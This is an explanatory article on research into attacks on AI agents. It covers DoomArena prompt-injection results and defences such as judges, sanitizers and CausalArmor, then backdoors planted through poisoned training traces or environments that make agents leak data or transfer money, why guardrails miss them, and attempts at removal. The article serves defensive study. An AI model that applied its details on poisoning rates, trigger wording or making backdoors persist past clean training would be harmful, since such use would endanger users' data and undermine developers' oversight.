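With no defence running, neither model completed any task while a pop-up was present. More than half of the pop-up attacks on Claude in the shop failed, but the pop-ups still kept it from completing its tasks.

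The project's website also reports a small study of agents that operate a whole computer from screenshots, using the OSWorld benchmark. Boisvert and colleagues inserted fake pop-ups into the screenshots. The attack succeeded 78.6% of the time against GPT-4o and 22.9% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Without an attack, GPT-4o completed only 5.7% of tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 13.9%.

### A judge that stops everything

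With the GPT-4o judge in place, attack success on the web fell to 0% for every model and every attack. Task success under attack also fell to 0%, because the agent stops as soon as the judge flags something. An undefended GPT-4o still completed 11.4% of the Reddit tasks with a hostile banner on the page. The judge therefore makes it easier for an attacker who only wants to disrupt the work, since an obvious attack is enough to stop the agent.

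The judge also raises false alarms. Kerboua and colleagues reused it in their FocusAgent study and found that, with no attack under way, it lowered task success from 51.8% to 46.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 61.4% to 55.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The judge did much worse against dishonest airline customers. It lowered the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o by less than seven points, and it also lowered the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks by 14 points. This is probably because hidden text addressed to AI agents looks suspicious wherever it appears, while a dishonest customer seeking compensation sounds much like one who deserves it.

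Boisvert and colleagues also report that guardrail models seem to fail, while judges based on powerful general models work better. The guardrail that failed was LlamaGuard, a small safety classifier from Meta that sorts messages into 14 categories of harm. To limit false alarms, the team had it flag only one category, "code interpreter abuse". LlamaGuard caught none of the τ-bench attacks and few of the web attacks.

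LlamaGuard, with 13 of its 14 categories ignored, gave no protection against prompt injection. That is hardly surprising, since tricking an agent into revealing a ZIP code has little to do with abusing a code interpreter. The team itself suspects that Meta didn't design LlamaGuard for this purpose. Because the finding rests on one classifier in this configuration, it provides little evidence about classifiers trained to detect injections.

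### Later use and criticism

Most documented uses of DoomArena in later research are by people who helped build it. Kerboua and colleagues, including Boisvert and Lacoste, criticised it, arguing that stopping the task is a poor defence and that the original web attacks are easy to spot because they are unrelated to the user's request.

They also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given only a written warning, resisted every pop-up but completed 20.2% of its tasks, compared with 58.8% when it had the same warning and was not attacked. A drop in task success under DoomArena's pop-ups is therefore not a reliable measure of how much the planted text influenced the agent.

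In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues used DoomArena to add data-stealing attacks to τ-bench. Four of the eight authors had also worked on DoomArena. Their defence is a *sanitizer*, a language model that rewrites each tool's output to remove planted instructions before the agent reads it. With GPT-4o as the agent, the sanitizer cut attack success from 56.1% to 0% and raised task success under attack from 47.4% to 63.9%. An injection detector also cut attack success to 0%, but the agent using it completed only 6.9% of tasks even without an attack.

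Bhagwatkar and colleagues warn that such zeros can be misleading, because the attacks in public benchmarks are weak. They tested a series of stronger attacks on part of AgentDojo, ending with an attacker that knew about the defence and revised its text over ten rounds. The sanitizer then let through 30% of attacks.

The furthest DoomArena has travelled from ServiceNow is to Google, though Dvijotham is a co-author there too. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, tested a defence on the 115 retail tasks. It steps in when the agent is about to do something risky, such as sending data, and measures how much each piece of text contributed to that decision:

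$$\Delta_X = \log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X)$$

Here *Y* is the proposed action, *C* is everything the agent has read, and *X* is one piece of it. The score is high if the action becomes much less likely without *X*. In normal work the user's request should have the highest score. If a product description scores higher, the program cleans that description, hides the agent's reasoning after it, and has the agent decide again.

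Without a defence, attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 88.9% of the tasks. CausalArmor reduced this to 3.7%, while ordinary task success fell from 73.6% to 71.0% and the agent took 38% longer. The 88.9% and GPT-4o's 34.8% can't be used to compare how easily the two models are fooled, because Kim and colleagues used an attacker that read the conversation and tailored its text, while the catalogue text on DoomArena's website is fixed.

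There is little evidence of wider adoption. The AI Alliance, a consortium that promotes open AI development, lists DoomArena as a project, but its page mostly repeats the team's own description. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the code repository dates from March 2025 and its latest recorded change was on 12 September 2025. The index also counted 45 stars and six forks that autumn, modest numbers for a public research tool. The record is too early to show whether maintenance continued.

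AgentDojo, which DoomArena was meant to improve on, is still in use. *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a model report from October 2026, measures prompt injection with an AgentDojo variant containing 949 attack scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 plays the attacker and can revise each attack up to six times.

### How newer models resist

DoomArena's 2025 results are now a historical baseline. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) points out that some of them can no longer be checked because Anthropic has retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That study tested pop-up attacks from another benchmark on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and only one of 30 trials led to an attempted compromise. Malicious text within the page's ordinary content led to attempts in five of 20 trials, although login pages mostly stopped the agents from doing harm.

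*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports results from a larger test, a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan. In the contest, 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model was successfully attacked, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker can keep trying, so the chance of eventually succeeding can be higher than these rates.

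Anthropic has since reported an attack success rate of zero for Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent across 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. In a broader Gray Swan test that allows 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The Decoder attributes the near-immunity to Opus 5 running in Anthropic's own software. Protections outside the model can make a large difference. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* reported a 31% hijacking rate for the Opus 4.8 browser agent without those protections.

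## Backdoors in AI agents and attempts to remove them, 2025 to 2026

DoomArena deals with attacks on agents while they are working. Boisvert's next papers study attacks during training, when an attacker plants a *backdoor*, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen *trigger* is present. The trigger can be a phrase, a place name, a range of internet addresses or a style of writing. One way to plant a backdoor is through the traces that developers use to fine-tune agents.

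*Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, by Boisvert, Puri and Drouin, gives the example of a product manager who asks an agent to draft a confidential strategy memo. While researching, the agent opens a blog post containing the trigger, a bland paragraph about web accessibility. This causes the agent to send the manager's request, including its financial figures, to the attacker's server. The agent then finishes the memo, and the manager notices nothing.

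Ordinary tests are bad at catching backdoors. A benchmark without the trigger measures only the agent's normal behaviour. Even if the trigger appears, the agent may leak the data and still complete the task, so its task success rate does not reveal the leak.

### Poisoned data and poisoned web pages

In *Silent Sabotage*, a paper for a 2025 ICML workshop, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues showed that altering 5% of an agent's training traces can make it leak confidential information whenever a tool or web page contains a trigger. They urged developers to scrutinise every process they use to collect training data.

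*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) expanded this work to three threat models: poisoned training data, a poisoned environment from which the developer collects traces, and a base model that already has a backdoor. Boisvert and Puri were equal first authors. The paper first appeared in October 2025. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2026) presented it as a poster at an ACM conference on AI agents in San Jose in May and revised it again in August.

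The team used τ-bench's retail and airline tasks and 165 WebArena tasks. The agents ran on small open models, mainly Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. An attack counted as successful if the agent sent sensitive data to the attacker's address.

To poison training data, an attacker poses as a supplier of traces. For the shop tasks, the team collected 4,000 clean samples and added others in which the trigger appears and the agent's next action leaks the customer's details. With 100 poisoned samples, the trained agent leaked data in 97.1% of tasks. With 80, it did so in 1.0%, and with 40, it never did. On WebArena, the attack succeeded 99.1% of the time with 454 poisoned samples, about 1% of the dataset. The smallest number with any effect was 225.

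These figures partly conflict with the best-known claim from the first version, that poisoning 2% of the traces produced a leak more than 80% of the time. In the August 2026 revision, 80 samples, exactly 2% of the shop data, had almost no effect. The WebArena results do fit the claim. The revised abstract uses the phrase "only a small number of demonstrations" instead of a percentage, though the 2% figure remains in the paper's ethics statement.

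The wording of the trigger also matters. At a 5% poisoning rate on WebArena, a natural-sounding 100-token trigger worked 98.2% of the time, while a string of random identifiers of the same length worked 8.4% of the time. Models evidently learn to associate an action with ordinary prose more easily than with random strings.

An attacker can poison the environment without access to the dataset. Developers often collect training data by recording a strong "teacher" model as it explores websites. An attacker who controls one of those sites can plant a prompt injection there. If the teacher follows the injection, the recorded trace includes the harmful action, and a smaller model later trained on that trace learns to copy the action.

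For WebArena, copies of Llama 3.1 70B explored the sites while other copies labelled the recordings with goals and discarded the poor ones. Despite this filtering, 1,242 of the roughly 54,000 samples in the dataset were poisoned. Agents trained on this data leaked information in 91.7% of tasks. The rate was 100% in the shop, where a compromised tool supplied the injection and 5% of the samples were poisoned.

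The trigger in this setting was the injected text itself, so Boisvert and colleagues checked whether they were only measuring prompt injection. Before training, the smaller models followed the same text 17% of the time in the shop and 41% on WebArena. Training on the poisoned traces therefore made them much more likely to follow it. This result is narrower than a backdoor with an innocent-looking trigger, because the text is openly an instruction, which a filter could detect.

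The poisoned agents did well at their normal work. In the environment experiments, task success rose from 22.6% for a model with no agent training to 43.8% in the shop, and from 0.6% to 16.3% on WebArena. Boisvert and colleagues warn that a developer might choose a compromised agent because it looks better. However, models trained on clean traces improved by about as much, so the poison had no visible effect on normal performance.

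Some harmful actions are easier to notice. When the team trained a WebArena agent to visit the attacker's website instead of leaking data, the attack worked 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. In *BackdoorAgent*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) also got mixed results from attacks on agents' planning, memory and tools. One attack on the memory of a coding agent running GPT-5 mini succeeded 90.7% of the time, and the agent was slightly more accurate than without an attack. When the same model answered questions, every attack cut its accuracy by at least 18 points.

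### Can clean training remove a backdoor?

In the third threat model, the attacker publishes a useful model that already contains a backdoor, and a developer fine-tunes it on clean data. Boisvert and colleagues started with models poisoned at rates of 50% for τ-bench and 25% for WebArena. These high rates are plausible because an attacker who trains the model can poison as much of the data as they like.

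Fine-tuning on clean data did little to remove the backdoors. On τ-bench, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time after training on up to 5,000 clean samples. This was a fairly weak attempt at removal, because only 70 of those samples came from the airline tasks used in the test and the rest were general examples of tool use. In a tougher test on WebArena, the team retrained the model on the dataset used to poison it, with the poisoned samples removed, and the attack still succeeded 100% of the time.

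Reinforcement learning did no better at removing the backdoor. The team took a model trained on shop data that was 5% poisoned and rewarded it for completing 200 clean tasks. After three passes, task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, but attack success barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared during this training, so the training never penalised the leak.

An independent study of software agents, *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), found that clean fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor much more. In the study, a comment in a code file triggered the agent to upload a file of credentials. The attack initially succeeded 100% of the time. After 3,000 training updates on clean traces, it succeeded 20% of the time on a model with seven billion parameters and 7% on one with 30 billion. After subsequent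 reinforcement learning, the rates were 20% and 8%.

The two teams agree about reinforcement learning but not about clean fine-tuning. Their counting methods may explain part of the difference in results. Zhan and colleagues checked one response after each trigger, while Boisvert and colleagues counted a leak at any point in a task, which can give the backdoor several chances. The triggers, models and training data also differed, and no experiment has separated these possible causes.

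Zhan and colleagues also showed that an attacker can use extra training before release to strengthen the backdoor and make later clean training less likely to disturb it. With this extra training, attack success on the seven-billion-parameter model was 74% after clean fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning, compared with 20% without it.

However, installing the original backdoor in their larger model cut its score on 300 software tasks from 33.7% to 6.7%. A developer who compared the model with the clean version would probably have noticed the drop.

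### Why the defences missed the behaviour

In October 2025, Boisvert and colleagues reported that two guardrail models and one detector based on a model's weights had all failed. The revised paper covers five guardrail models. It uses four to screen training data, the number given in its abstract, and tests two on the running agent. Granite Guardian is used for both.

The table shows the percentage of poisoned samples that each data screener caught, followed by the percentage of clean samples it wrongly flagged.

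| Guardrail model | Poisoned data, shop | Poisoned data, WebArena | Poisoned environment, shop | Poisoned environment, WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.0 / 0.9 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| AprielGuard | 4.3 / 6.3 | 3.2 / 0.6 | 9.7 / 6.5 | 69.3 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.0 / 0.2 | 1.0 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 0.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.8 / 51.8 | 7.5 / 9.3 | 20.8 / 50.3 | 6.6 / 6.0 |

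Most of these screeners were close to useless. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half the clean shop data because it reacted to customers' addresses and card numbers, whether or not there was an attack. AprielGuard was the exception, catching 69.3% of the poisoned WebArena samples in the environment test with no false alarms. The abstract's statement that the safeguards "fail to detect or prevent" the behaviour leaves out this result.

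Boisvert and colleagues reply that AprielGuard would still leave more than 370 poisoned samples, well over the 225 needed for any effect. The attack barely begins to work at 225 samples and nearly always works at 454, but both thresholds come from experiments with directly poisoned data. The team did not train a model on the filtered traces, so the attack's success after screening is unknown. Their argument is stronger for the shop, where the best screener would leave about 158 samples and 100 had been enough.

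Guardrails on the running agent did little to stop the leaks. LlamaFirewall reduced leaks on WebArena from 91.7% to 84.6% of tasks and had no effect in the shop. Granite Guardian made no useful difference in either.

The weight-based detector, *Watch the Weights*, compares a fine-tuned model with its base model to find the main directions in which training changed it. It then flags tasks that produce unusual activity along those directions. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless τ-bench tasks and 100% of harmless WebArena samples, so it barely distinguished attacks from harmless tasks. Boisvert and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the data they used to define normal activity, which differed from the agent's real tasks.

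Their broader explanation is that the guardrails check inputs and actions in isolation. The user may have asked the agent to send data to a web address, so to recognise a leak, a guardrail must take into account the user's goal and what has happened so far.

Boisvert and colleagues call for "rigorous security vetting of data collection pipelines and model supply chains". In the ServiceNow post, they also ask for better ways to verify data, safer fine-tuning methods and guardrails that follow an agent's behaviour over time. In the revised paper, they suggest penalising harmful intermediate steps during reinforcement learning, where the reward usually depends only on the final result. They also ask for training methods that can neutralise a backdoor inherited from a base model.

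### Training away a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

A developer who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't train the model to ignore it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri et al., 2026), with Boisvert as third author, examines an indirect method. The defender installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this also removes the original backdoor. The team tested the method on one model, Qwen3-8B, with tasks from AgentDyn, an extension of AgentDojo.

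In one example, the attacker's backdoor makes the agent transfer money whenever the user connects from a certain range of internet addresses. The defender, who doesn't know this, installs a second backdoor that leaks a file whenever a request is in formal, bureaucratic language. The defender then fine-tunes the model on examples of formal requests being handled normally. When a user then connects from the attacker's address range, the agent does the requested task and transfers no money.

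The two steps have separate results. In the table below, the first entry relevant to a defender is how often the original backdoor disappeared when the team had installed the second backdoor and done nothing else.

| Original backdoor after installing the second | Meaning | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | The original action was gone, and the model mostly stopped announcing the trigger | 56 |
| Rerouted | The model still announced the trigger but no longer took the original action | 19 |
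| Partly preserved | The original action survived in weakened form | 10 |
| Persistent | The original action still occurred at least half the time | 15 |
| No result | The second backdoor failed to install | 15 |

Huang and colleagues report that about 56% of backdoors were erased "across 115 experiments", but the appendix shows that this percentage is based on only the 100 cases in which the second backdoor installed properly. Across all 115, the rate is 49%.

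Huang and colleagues describe "rerouted" backdoors as taken over, meaning that the attacker's trigger sets off the defender's backdoor, but this happened at least half the time in only eight of the 19 cases. Some of the "erased" backdoors had also been taken over, without the announcement that would have revealed it. Huang and colleagues describe the response of the defender's backdoor as harmless, but in their experiments they drew its actions from the same list as the attacker's, which included money transfers and file deletion. A real defender could choose a harmless action, which would make a takeover much less dangerous.

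The original backdoor never persisted when both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages or two places. The team had trained the model to announce each trigger with a set phrase, and triggers of the same type shared a phrase. They think the second backdoor overwrote the link between that phrase and the original action. A real attacker has no reason to include such an announcement, so the pattern may not hold outside the experiment.

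Training the model to ignore the second trigger removed most of what was left. In 35 of 40 runs, the original attack's success rate fell below 5%. The runs disproportionately involved backdoors that had not fully persisted after the first step, so they probably overstate the method's effectiveness somewhat.

Huang and colleagues don't report a control in which they only continued training the backdoored model on clean data. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) ran this control in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, using six language models that generated text rather than acting as agents. The clean training left the backdoors intact, while removing one backdoor often suppressed others. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal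 of other kinds. These results support the basic idea behind the defence, but suggest that its success depends on what the hidden backdoor does.

An attacker can also plant several backdoors at once. When Huang and colleagues installed two to four together, adding a new defensive backdoor erased only 28 of 78, or 36%. In another test, they assumed that the defender had discovered one of the original triggers, and training the model to ignore it cleared 52 of 60 other backdoors. Removing a backdoor triggered by internet addresses did the least to clear the others. In one model, a French-language backdoor that sent money still worked 100% of the time afterwards.

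A backdoor's durability may also depend on which model generated the poisoned traces. The team rebuilt five persistent backdoors made with Kimi K2.5's traces, this time using traces from Qwen3.7-Max. Both versions worked 100% of the time at first, but the defensive step erased four of the five new ones. Five cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that a defence tested on traces from only one teacher model may seem more or less effective than it is.

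After the clean-up in the money-transfer example, the model still detected the address range but no longer acted on it. Huang and colleagues found this using the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words a model's internal activity is making more likely. Before the clean-up, words related to the trigger dominated layers 24 to 35. Afterwards, words for the normal reply dominated the final layers, but some trigger-related words remained among the top ten candidates in the layers before them. The team did not test whether further training could make the address range trigger the money transfer again.
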